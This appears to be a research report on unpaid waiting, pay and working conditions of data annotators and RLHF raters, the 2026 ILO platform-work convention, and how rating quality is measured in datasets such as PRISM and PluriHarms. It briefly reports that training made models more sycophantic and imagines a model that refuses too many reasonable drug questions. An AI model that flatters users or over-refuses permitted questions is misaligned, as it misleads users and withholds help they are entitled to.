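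The workers also differ in how easily they can ask colleagues for help. Riders in Pune solved problems with whoever was standing nearby, and an office worker can ask the person at the next desk. The Aapti Institute found that working in the same building also helps data workers support each other and organise. A freelancer who doesn't recognise a slang word for a drug has no colleague in the room to ask. Searching online takes time, which may be unpaid, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid posting the prompt in a chat group. This suggests that freelance raters find it harder than riders to share what they know, though no study has compared the two directly.

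### Checking a meal and checking a rating

A delivery record describes an event that other people can see. If the app shows that a meal has arrived and it hasn't, the customer will complain. A rating is itself the product, and no customer is there to notice if it was done carelessly.

The company can ask a second person to rate the same pair, or compare the label with an expert's answer. These checks are useful, but each adds another opinion. If two hurried raters choose A because it is shorter, their agreement doesn't make A the safer response.

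Many image labels are easier to check. At PriceWise, a deputy team leader who doubted a match could open both product pages and look again. Anyone can see whether a box on a video frame has a drone inside it. Other image labels are harder to check. Anju Kumari, an annotator in Jharkhand, described labelling video to teach an AI system whether a person at a cash machine was "likely a burglar, or someone genuinely drawing cash". Unless someone knows what happened next, that label is a guess about a stranger's intentions. Ratings also vary in how easily they can be checked. A program can test computer code, and a doctor can check a claim about a drug dose, but no test can show how much caution an answer about drugs should contain.

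Mistakes in ratings also take longer to discover. A customer who gets the wrong meal can complain that evening, and the company knows which rider brought it. A mistaken rating is used to train a reward model along with thousands of other ratings. If the finished model refuses too many reasonable questions about drugs, its developer may notice the pattern but would struggle to trace it to particular raters or to a week when the vendor raised its targets.

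Riders who tap "reached" early may distort the deadlines for later riders, much as bad ratings affect a model. But a delivery company can send someone to time the journey, while no comparable measurement can settle a disputed safety rating.

The lack of an outside check can hurt raters as well. A rider accused of failing to deliver can point to a photograph or the phone's location, but a freelance rater whose work the client rejects can only argue that the rating was reasonable. The person who judges that argument may also be the one who would have to pay.

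### What the new platform treaty covers

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty applies to online work such as data labelling as well as to delivery, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States, where 20 of SOMO's 30 vendors have their headquarters, voted against it.

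Under Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a platform is a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. Swiggy and Zomato fit this definition, and a site like Outlier appears to. An annotation office may not, especially if a team leader hands out the tasks. Two Aapti researchers argue in The Wire that rules written for platforms will solve only part of the problem, because data work also goes through outsourcing companies.

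The treaty requires governments to divide responsibility for subcontracted work between the platform and any intermediary that supplies it with workers. But an AI company that buys ratings from a platform is normally a client, and no article gives clients specific duties over pay or hours. A client that sets a low price and a tight deadline would have few obligations under the treaty, even though both affect the raters' work.

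The ILO convention's rules on pay depend on whether a worker counts as an employee. Article 10 requires platforms to pay everyone on time and in full, but only employees must receive the minimum wage. For other workers, governments need only "give consideration" to it. Sangam Tripathy, who advises an Indian federation of app-based drivers and riders, argues in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* that this leaves freelance crowdworkers exposed to piece rates below the minimum wage. The same gap affects riders whom the law treats as self-employed.

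No article of the Convention counts waiting as working time or requires anyone to pay for it. Fairwork (2025) had warned, in a policy brief on an early draft, that vague wording on working time would let platforms avoid paying for waits. The international union confederation ITUC (2025) wanted pay to cover all the time workers are at a platform's disposal, starting when they log on. Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *The ILO Platform Labor Convention and Data Work*, asked for training, waiting and preparation to count as paid time for data workers. A month before the vote, Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) made a similar request about waiting. The final text defines pay as the amount due "in exchange for the work performed", so waiting is unpaid unless national law, a collective agreement or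 the worker's contract provides for it.

Health and safety rules may offer an indirect way to challenge unpaid waiting. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, lists unpaid waiting among the health and safety risks of platform work, and Article 4 of the Convention requires governments to take measures against work-related injury and illness. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and courts may read the article more narrowly. Even on his reading, a government could limit fatigue and still leave the waiting unpaid. The ILO had also planned a non-binding Recommendation with more detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time.

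Two other provisions matter more to freelance raters than to riders. Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a review if an automated system withholds money or suspends an account. That wouldn't obviously help a rater whose work a human client had rejected, though Article 21 provides for access to some way of settling disputes. Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply. This matters little to a rider in Hyderabad working for an Indian company. But a rater there who works for an American platform may have a contract that sends disputes to a foreign court, where, De Stefano points out, a case could cost more than the claim is worth.

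None of this is binding yet. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) explains that the treaty binds only countries that have ratified it. It comes into force 12 months after the first two ratifications, so no worker could rely on it before June 2027.

### India's labour codes and waiting time

India has replaced much of its older labour law with four codes, on wages, social security, industrial relations, and workplace safety and conditions. The social security code defines gig and platform workers and provides for benefits such as health and maternity cover. But Yashweer Singh argues that the code also makes it easier for companies to treat annotators as independent contractors, who have no right to severance pay or strict limits on their hours. He adds that the wages code extends minimum wage protection but is poorly suited to work paid by the task.

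Singh's opinion piece describes annotators mainly as contractors or gig workers. That description fits freelancers better than the staff at Anolytics, who have a monthly salary, a fixed shift and a manager who approves their leave. Office workers like these should have ordinary employee protections, although short contracts and weak enforcement may make these protections hard to use.

Some states have gone further for platform workers. Rajasthan passed a law in 2023 that created a welfare board funded by a levy on transactions. Karnataka's law requires platforms to contribute to social security, handle complaints and give workers information about automated systems. The Aapti researchers think such laws could help data workers, but doubt that a state or even a national government can properly regulate a chain that crosses several countries.

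Singh doesn't discuss waiting, but if he is right that limits on hours come with employee status, a rider or freelance rater has no legally defined working day for a wait to count towards. An annotator on a monthly salary is better off, because the employer pays for the whole shift, including gaps between batches. Kashyap's mornings in front of an empty task list fell outside any such shift, and the new treaty alone would not have entitled him to payment for that time.

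## How rating quality is measured, and what the records leave out

A company that buys ratings has to check their quality itself, because no customer calls to complain about a bad one. It can test raters on items with known answers, compare raters with each other, see whether their ratings predict what people choose later, or show a rater the same item twice. Each method misses some mistakes, and none measures working conditions, so a poor result doesn't show whether the raters were rushed, had bad instructions or faced hard questions.

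### Accuracy on items with known answers

For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 108 people in the United States to score 150 prompts for the harm that could follow if an AI model gave a helpful answer. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. Three attention checks required a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60 on the 100-point scale. Eight people failed at least one, and the researchers removed their ratings. The other 100 also scored three clearly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three harmless ones, which averaged 7.

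This is good evidence that the participants understood the scale and were paying some attention. It is much weaker evidence that they judged the other 150 prompts well, because the researchers aimed to take 64% of those from the middle of the range, where the right score is not obvious. A tired rater can still tell a question about bombing a skyscraper from one about improving a CV. Raters may also recognise attention checks and concentrate only on them.

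Borderline prompts have no answer key until someone settles the disagreement. A company can use its own policy as the key, but then it measures how well raters follow that policy. On the question about injecting a drug, a rater who preferred Response B would be right under some policies and wrong under others.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose five people rate two items. The first is a prompt containing drug slang that none of them knows, and all five mark it harmless. The second is the injection question. Three raters prefer A because practical advice might encourage someone to go ahead, and two prefer B because the advice might prevent an infection.

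Five raters make ten pairs whose ratings can be compared. All ten pairs agree on the slang prompt, even though all five raters are wrong. Only four pairs agree on the injection question, although every rater had a good reason for their rating. A manager who looks only at agreement will trust the slang ratings and doubt the injection ratings.

Published agreement rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a rate of 63% among Anthropic's annotators, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between A and B by tossing coins. If every pair of responses has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability *p*, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 63% whether each rater is right about 75% of the time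 or only about 25% of the time. If some pairs have no right answer, we can infer even less from the rate about how careful the raters were.

Some disagreement among raters clearly has causes other than carelessness. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These effects were small, with personal traits alone explaining about 2% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

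A second test in the same study is more persuasive. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 some of one person's scores and had it predict that person's other scores. Its predictions were off by about 19 points on average, compared with 25 when it used scores pooled across the group. If people's scores differed only through random error, using a person's own scores wouldn't have made the predictions more accurate.

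High agreement between raters can also be a warning sign. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that raters who work under the same conditions may come to share a bias that agreement checks would not remove. They present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. The logic is sound, though, because if everyone in an office starts to favour the shorter response late in the day, agreement in that office will rise.

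### Prediction of later choices

If ratings capture what people want, they should help predict what the same people choose later. The best evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to AI models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100.

Two years later, 530 of them returned for a second study. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's old ratings and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants compared these two with the original model and with one that worked from a written description of each participant, without knowing which was which.

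The 2023 ratings partly predicted participants' later choices. After one reply from each model, participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. The small gap between the two trained versions suggests that a person's own ratings added little beyond what the whole group's ratings provided.

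However, the trained models also wrote longer replies, which people like. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of being the favourite. Once the researchers allowed for length, much of the advantage of training on everyone's ratings disappeared. Training had also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they flattered people or agreed too readily, and participants gave higher scores to such replies.

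Ratings can predict later choices partly because both have the same weakness, such as a preference for flattery. If someone rewards flattery in 2023 and again in 2025, the first rating predicts the later choice, but the flattering answer isn't necessarily a good one. The problem could be worse for safety ratings, because the user who enjoys an answer may not be the person it harms.

What counts as a later choice also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that the model participants spoke to first, or wrote most to, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four models. But people may write more to a model because it misunderstood them, so the low match doesn't mean the ratings were wrong.

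A simpler comparison uses answers given a few minutes apart, rather than two years. Participants both scored and ranked the four models at the end of each set of conversations. The highest-scoring model was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. Tied scores may account for some of the mismatches, but people still often gave different answers to nearly the same question.

### Self-consistency and its effect on harm verdicts

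Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Some inconsistent ratings are hard to defend. One PRISM participant saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

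Many of the other cases are less clear. In PRISM, the replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and came from the same model in only 44. Where the replies differed, different scores may have been justified. Participants also scored each reply while looking at others, so the same greeting could score lower beside a better reply than beside a worse one. After the opening turn, they saw two replies from the same model together, and some of the "repeats" may have appeared on the same screen.

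The PluriHarms count has a bigger problem because, by the researchers' own analysis, the two prompts differ in meaning in four of its seven pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues thought the second should score higher, and on average it did, by 51 to 28. A participant who scored it 20 points higher was therefore right, but still counts towards the 240.

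The researchers also made a stricter count, which included only pairs of prompts that meant the same thing but scored more than 30 points apart, and pairs that differed in meaning and scored more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction. That left 78 of the 673 pairs, or 11.6%. This figure depends on one researcher's judgement of which prompts were equivalent and which should score higher, but it is still a better estimate of unreliable rating than 36%.

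Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency to test whether it affects harm scores. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random selections of that person's scores. The less consistent half of the participants scored content as 13.2 points less harmful on average.

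Those 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The reported figure of 18.6% for prompts whose majority verdict reverses when these raters are removed also seems too high. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, counting any score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Those add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the two. If so, removing inconsistent raters alone changes about 11% of verdicts. The share would probably be lower in an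 ordinary set of prompts, because PluriHarms consists largely of borderline ones, where a small shift can tip the majority.

The measure may also penalise careful raters. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One rater gives all five a score of 90. Another reads them closely and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second rater looks both less consistent and more lenient, with an average of 50. Comparing each rater's variation with their own usual level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The problem could explain part of the link between inconsistency and low harm scores.

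A rater can also be consistent without being good. Someone who always marks down replies that mention drugs, for example, will score very well for self-consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Whether working conditions explain the inconsistency

The evidence from PluriHarms doesn't support tiredness or carelessness among workers as the whole explanation for inconsistent ratings. Everyone in the dataset had passed the attention checks, and as a group they easily separated the clearly harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

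Inconsistency also depended heavily on the subject. For the two reactor prompts, 24% of participants gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The same people rated both pairs in the same session and in random order, so tiredness alone should have affected the ratings of both pairs about equally. The comparison is imperfect because tired people may struggle more with technical language, and because scores for the harmless questions were so close to zero that there was little room for a gap.

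Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether personal traits predicted which raters would be inconsistent. Age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures all had very small effects. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, so a company couldn't solve the problem by screening out a certain type of rater.

But a person's traits don't show the conditions they worked under. Income, for example, doesn't show whether they had to rush a particular task. Both studies also offered all their participants the same hourly rate for the same kind of task, so neither could show what happens when pay or time pressure changes. The table shows what the researchers reported about working conditions.

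| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | £9 an hour, for completed stages only | $15 an hour |
| Time spent | Length and finishing time of each conversation | Median of 65 minutes |
| Breaks | None described, though some people took several sessions | Two minutes before the ratings |
| Other tasks done that day | Not described | Not described |
| Searching or waiting for studies | Not described | Not described |
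| Advice from other people | Not described | Not described |

Even with the details in the table, PRISM's hourly rate doesn't show whether participants received a fixed payment or were paid for the time they took. Kirk and colleagues told them to expect the task to take 55 to 65 minutes, but it took 70 on average. If each participant received a fixed £9 for an expected hour, someone who took the average time earned £7.71 an hour and had a reason to hurry, which they wouldn't have had if pay rose with the time taken.

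The recorded times have limits too. The longest PRISM conversation lasted 286 minutes, because the clock kept running when people left and came back. In PluriHarms, participants answered 60 questions about themselves before they started on the prompts, so a 65-minute session allowed less than 20 seconds on average for each question or prompt. That is little time for a technical request about a reactor, though it may be enough for a question about the weather.

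By contrast, both datasets contain detailed information about who the participants were. PluriHarms includes measures of each person's empathy, moral values and imagination, but apparently nothing on how long they had already spent on other paid tasks.

People paid by the hour for a single session also rate inconsistently, so inconsistent ratings can occur without poor conditions. These two datasets can't show whether unpaid waiting, low pay or long days make ratings worse.

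### What datasets and laboratories disclose

PRISM and PluriHarms are unusually well-documented academic projects. The labels that train commercial models are harder to examine. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and lists "Who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions. Another is whether people's preferences change when they do the same kind of labelling repeatedly.

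According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an outside researcher with a set of preference labels can usually see the prompt, the responses and which one the rater preferred. Timestamps are often available. Codes that identify individual raters may be included, but not reliably, and without them nobody can check whether a rater's own choices are consistent. The data usually don't show the rater's workload, time on task, breaks, access to support or previous exposure to distressing content. Records of how the company assigned tasks are often missing too.

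Dataset papers seem more likely to mention pay than any other working condition, but they report it in very different ways. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of what language technology papers reported about their annotators from 2018 to 2025, separates papers that give an actual amount from those that say only that annotators were paid. Even an actual amount may not show how much annotators earn per hour. An annotator who gets $0.05 a task earns $10 an hour if each task takes 18 seconds, but $6 if each takes 30 seconds. If the faster annotator also spends 15 unpaid minutes looking for tasks for every paid hour, the $10 rate falls to $8.

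The dataset paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) directly mentions unpaid job searching when describing the arrangements at two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs, "thereby reducing unpaid labour time spent on looking for jobs". This acknowledgement in a technical paper is useful, but a policy meant to reduce searching doesn't show how much remains.

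The same paper suggests that freelance annotators are not always isolated. Scale AI runs discussion channels with trained moderators, where annotators may be able to ask about items they are unsure of. Translated lets annotators appeal against bad reviews. Neither arrangement shows whether a rater asked for help before making a particular choice.

The laboratories' own documents give less detail. Anthropic's system card mentions crowd workers but not their pay, and the training section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention paid raters. Readers can't use either document to compare ratings made under good and bad conditions.

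The vendors probably hold much of the missing information. A platform can log when a rater opens a task and what they worked on before, and team leaders at Anolytics time the annotators' lunch breaks. Some of the missing information may not be in any company's records. If a freelancer spends an hour searching three websites and finds work on the third, that website may record only the time after the search ended.

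## Unpaid waiting, searching and training

A browser plugin can record some of the searching that a website's own records leave out. Toxtli and colleagues built one for their 2021 study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 100 workers ran it for a week while they completed 40,903 tasks. It timed their work on each task and their other activity on the site, such as searching for tasks, messaging clients and checking their earnings.

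Workers spent a median of 67 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activity, so about a third of their time was unpaid. Median pay was $3.76 an hour counting only the time on tasks, and $2.83 counting the unpaid time too.

That is a fall of 25%, not 33%. For any one worker, the percentage fall in hourly pay equals the unpaid share of their time, but the medians of the two can differ. Suppose three workers earn $2, $4 and $6 per paid hour, and spend a half, a quarter and a third of their time unpaid. The median unpaid share is a third. Counting all their time, they earn $1, $3 and $4 an hour, so median pay falls by a quarter, from $4 to $3. Something similar probably happened on Mechanical Turk. If every worker there had lost a third of their hourly pay, the median would have dropped to about $2.50.

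The study's other medians need the same care, because no single typical worker fits all the figures. Median daily earnings were $8.07, which for 67 minutes of work would come to more than $7 an hour, nearly twice the reported rate.

The plugin probably missed some unpaid time, such as time spent watching an empty list of tasks, because it counted a page only while the worker was scrolling, typing or moving the mouse. Workers guessed that they spent two hours a day on unpaid activity. The size of any overestimate is unclear, because the paper reports a measured figure of 33 minutes in one place but medians of over an hour and a half for most groups of workers elsewhere.

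The unpaid share of working time was 45% for the 45 workers in India and 23% for the 41 in the United States. The difference came mostly from paid work, which took a median of 42 minutes a day in India and 88 in the United States. Unpaid work differed less, at 35 and 27 minutes.

Some unpaid time came from tasks that expired before the worker submitted them. This happened to 37% of the workers. Those who lost the most had often claimed many tasks at once to stop other people taking them, then couldn't finish them all in time.

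Larger studies also found low pay. *A data-driven analysis of workers' earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Adams, Hara and colleagues) reported median earnings of about $2 an hour, based on records of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. That figure depends on how the study treated searching, rejected work and tasks that workers started but never submitted. *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms* (Howson, Valente and Graham, 2022) covered a wider range of platforms and reported an average of more than eight unpaid hours a week.

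### Unpaid time in model rating

Most tasks in the plugin study took less than a minute, but comparing two long model answers can take much longer. No similar measurement is known for the websites where people rate model answers, so the evidence there comes from interviews and surveys.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* has the most detailed interviews. Two reporters spoke at length to more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, John, lived in Brighton and joined Outlier in December 2024 to write prompts and judge the answers. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At the starting rate of $15 an hour, he would have made $540 for those 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, less than the British minimum wage. He spent two hours preparing for a project that never went ahead. The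 12 hours don't include the long gaps between tasks.

Other Outlier workers described times when the site had no tasks for them, which they called the "empty queue". Some projects also paid nothing for tasks that workers didn't finish in time. One teacher in the United States spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and faced getting no pay when time ran out. A worker in North Carolina said the system discarded everything when the timer stopped. If that is usual, the finished data will contain fewer judgements from people who work slowly and carefully.

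An Outlier worker in India compared answers from two models to the same prompt, the task on which RLHF depends. The worker spent about five hours a day on this for roughly three days and earned $20 to $30, but Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. Even full payment would have been only $1.30 to $2 an hour. This is one person's report, and platforms can have good reasons to close accounts, such as fraud, but the worker asked for an explanation and didn't get a proper answer. It is unknown whether Outlier passed the ratings on to its client.

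AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about the accusations of wage theft, and the company replied without answering the specific questions. Its parent, Scale AI, told SOMO that it had minimum-wage safeguards. Even if those safeguards covered John's paid hours, he could still earn less than the minimum wage once he counted his unpaid training.

Workers at Mindrift, another site that offers "AI tutor" jobs, described similar experiences in the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). Mindrift pays workers for each task they complete accurately. Tasneem, in South Africa, had been with the company for more than a year and spent much of her day refreshing her screen. When Mindrift announced a project called Elephant, workers had to post an elephant emoji to show interest, and she said anyone too slow missed out. Blessing, in Nigeria, spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month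 for work. Mindrift later blocked her account, which had about $140 in it.

A Mindrift spokesperson said that the number of tasks fluctuates, and that the company needs a large pool of people because most of them work only a few hours a week. This is a sensible way to prepare for unpredictable orders, but it leaves workers waiting without pay. Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 jobs between March and July 2025, under only 238 titles, and by July its online community had 10,000 members. A website that pays by the task loses little when people wait, as does a delivery company with too many riders. Researchers writing in Social Europe also found unpaid waiting and searching in both delivery and online freelancing.

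Outlier also recruits on a large scale, although the HelpSteer3-Preference paper described limits on sign-ups. The Pulitzer Center's reporters found more than 42,000 Outlier jobs advertised on LinkedIn on one day in May 2025. Both reports could be accurate, because an advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire and a company may post the same role in many places.

The campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Two-thirds said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% said more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Unpaid training was much more common among independent contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%).

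For someone on the survey's median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, three unpaid hours of waiting each week would reduce the real rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight to $11.76. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may be too high for American data workers as a whole.

### Rushing to make up lost income

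If a platform pays $1 a rating, a rater who spends four minutes on each one earns $15 an hour. If a quarter of the rater's working time is unpaid, the real rate is $11.25. The rater can get back to $15 by spending three minutes on each rating. On the question about injecting a drug, the rater might have used the fourth minute to check that the helpline number in Response A was real, or that the advice in Response B was sound.

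However, rushing helps only if another rating is available. When the queue is empty, a rater who finishes early waits longer. The incentive to rush is strongest when many raters share a queue and the first to finish can claim the next task. It also depends on how the platform calculates pay. John earned an hourly rate, so hurrying would have cost him money unless he was close to the limit for a task.

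Raters might also accept the lower income and work at the same speed. Limited evidence suggests that online workers aim for a particular amount. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment by Horton and Chilton in which many Mechanical Turk workers aimed for totals such as multiples of five cents, but wanting to reach a round number is very different from needing to pay the rent.

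### When higher pay improved accuracy

Early experiments mostly suggested that paying people more doesn't improve the quality of their work, which counts against the idea that low earnings make them careless. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that Mechanical Turk workers on higher pay did more tasks but didn't do them any better. The workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

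Ho and colleagues tried to find out why later studies disagreed. They offered American workers on the same website $0.50 for a short task and gave some of them the chance to earn another $1.

| Task | Who got the extra $1 | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes in an article | Everyone | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes in an article | People who found 75% of the mistakes that others found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
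| Spotting differences between pictures | Everyone | More correct answers |
| Spotting differences between pictures | People who got 80% right | More correct answers than when everyone got it |
| Copying out handwriting | People who got 90% of the words right | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | People who got 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right | No clear effect |

The researchers think higher pay improves quality on tasks where extra effort improves it. Workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each additional minute they spent proofreading, but those who spent longer on the handwriting or speech tasks were no more accurate. The handwriting was easy enough that workers without a bonus got 95% of the words right. The speech was harder, and they got only 75% right, but listening again didn't help workers who couldn't understand the accent. Mason and Watts may have found no improvement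 because they gave their workers additional instructions, which could have shown them how much care the job required.

Judging model answers probably involves both types of task. Checking a helpline number is like proofreading, because a rater who takes more time will catch more errors. Recognising local slang for a drug is like understanding an accent, because a rater who has never heard the word may miss it however much they are paid. Higher pay also can't make raters agree on how cautious an answer should be.

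Fear of losing pay may sometimes make people more careful. In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues promised some workers the basic payment if they found just one mistake. When no bonus was offered, workers with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without it. The researchers concluded that people on Mechanical Turk normally work harder than they are told to because a client might reject their work. But workers also learned from the promise that finding one mistake was enough, so the result doesn't show that secure pay makes people careless.

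The way a company pays workers can matter as much as the amount. Mason and Watts got better work for less money when they paid workers for completing a quota than when they paid for each item. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected Mechanical Turk workers' effort and attention. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. That scheme makes sense for questions with a right answer, but on the injection question it would reward raters for guessing the majority's opinion.

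These results may not apply fully to raters in India. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues, in *Motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, compared how hard people in six countries worked for money and for other reasons, such as helping someone. Money's advantage over the other reasons was larger in the United States and Britain than in India and the other three countries. The study measured effort rather than accuracy, so Indian raters might respond less to a bonus but be just as careful.

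### Skimming unpaid instructions

Instructions can matter more than bonuses. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group had detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, another had incomplete rules, and a third had only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus for accuracy.

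People with the detailed rules got 85.6% of the photographs right, compared with 74.9% for those with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference. People who could earn it got 80.1% right, and the others got 78.2%. Those who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph, but the extra time clearly improved accuracy only for those who had the detailed rules.

Part of the rules' advantage comes from how the researchers defined a right answer. One of them had labelled the photographs by following the same rules, so a person who thought a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail got that photograph wrong. Similarly, when a company marks safety ratings against its own policy, a rater who hasn't read the policy can get ratings wrong however carefully they compare the responses.

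The experiment doesn't show what happens when people skim the instructions. These stayed on the screen, and participants received £4.50 for a task that took less than five minutes on average, so they had little reason to skim. But a freelance rater who skims ten pages of unpaid guidance may end up applying something close to the general standard. If so, the difference of almost 11 percentage points gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could fall, though only for photographs of doorways.

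Some American raters have a financial reason to skip training. One told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. If many raters skip training on the same policy update, they may all keep applying the old rule, and checks on agreement between raters won't reveal the error.

### Working at night and leaving the job

When tasks are scarce, people work at whatever hour tasks appear. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks arrived at around 1 am, and the tasks were gone by the time the worker woke up. Others stayed up all night to get them. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, said she used to leave her computer on and start at 3 am if a good job came up.

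The problem could be worse in India if American clients release tasks during their own office hours, because a working day in California is about 9.30 pm to 5.30 am Indian time in summer. Tired raters may make more mistakes, but neither AlgorithmWatch nor the American survey compared work quality at different times of day.

Unpaid time may also drive away people who have become good at the job. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. Chinese platforms often paid only after someone had checked and approved the work. Companies wanted to keep experienced workers, who are faster and don't need training, but many left because the pay was poor. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained recruits for several companies in Kenya, told the Pulitzer Center that most received nothing for their first month's work, and that perhaps ten out of 100 stayed.

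Newcomers may have the most unpaid time. In the plugin study, the 21 workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification spent about 20% of their time on unpaid activity, compared with 43% for everyone else. Toxtli and colleagues warn that the group is small and that better tools may explain the difference. But if experience does reduce unpaid time, many people will leave before they benefit.

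The accuracy a company loses when experienced workers leave depends on the task. Laux and colleagues found that people with annotation experience were only about two percentage points more accurate than beginners on the photographs of entrances, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Experience probably matters more for safety ratings, which involve long policies and unfamiliar slang, but none of these researchers tested that.

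### Low pay and unpaid waiting

None of these experiments tested the effect of unpaid waiting. They varied what people earned for a task they already had. Waiting happens before and after the task, and it could affect quality even if total income stayed the same.

Suppose one rater earns $15 an hour for three hours and waits a fourth hour unpaid, while another earns $11.25 an hour for four hours without a break. Both make $45 in four hours. The first may be annoyed by the wait, or afraid to return a task they don't understand in case no other comes. But they might be better rested and more careful with the few tasks they get. An experiment that compared only $15 with $11.25 an hour couldn't show which of these effects was stronger.

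A company that wants better ratings could pay more for each one. This would make up for some of the lost income, and it might improve quality on tasks like proofreading. But Mason and Watts found that people who earn more per task also choose to do more tasks. If the number of ratings is fixed, higher pay per rating could therefore bring more people into the queue and make everyone wait longer. Paying raters for the time they wait would instead give the company a reason to keep the queue short.

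## Time limits, fatigue and distressing material

Hourly pay doesn't stop raters from rushing if each task has a time limit. Ed Stackhouse had rated Google's products for ten years, most recently its chatbot Bard. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he said raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to check for accuracy.

Stackhouse said that an automated system locked the accounts of raters who took too long, and that they could go days or weeks without paid work. Raters could hand back a task that didn't allow enough time, but the system also locked out people who handed back too many. He said most raters just rated as accurately as they could in the time they had. He earned $14.50 an hour, the same rate that Appen's Google raters had won that year, so he probably worked for Appen.

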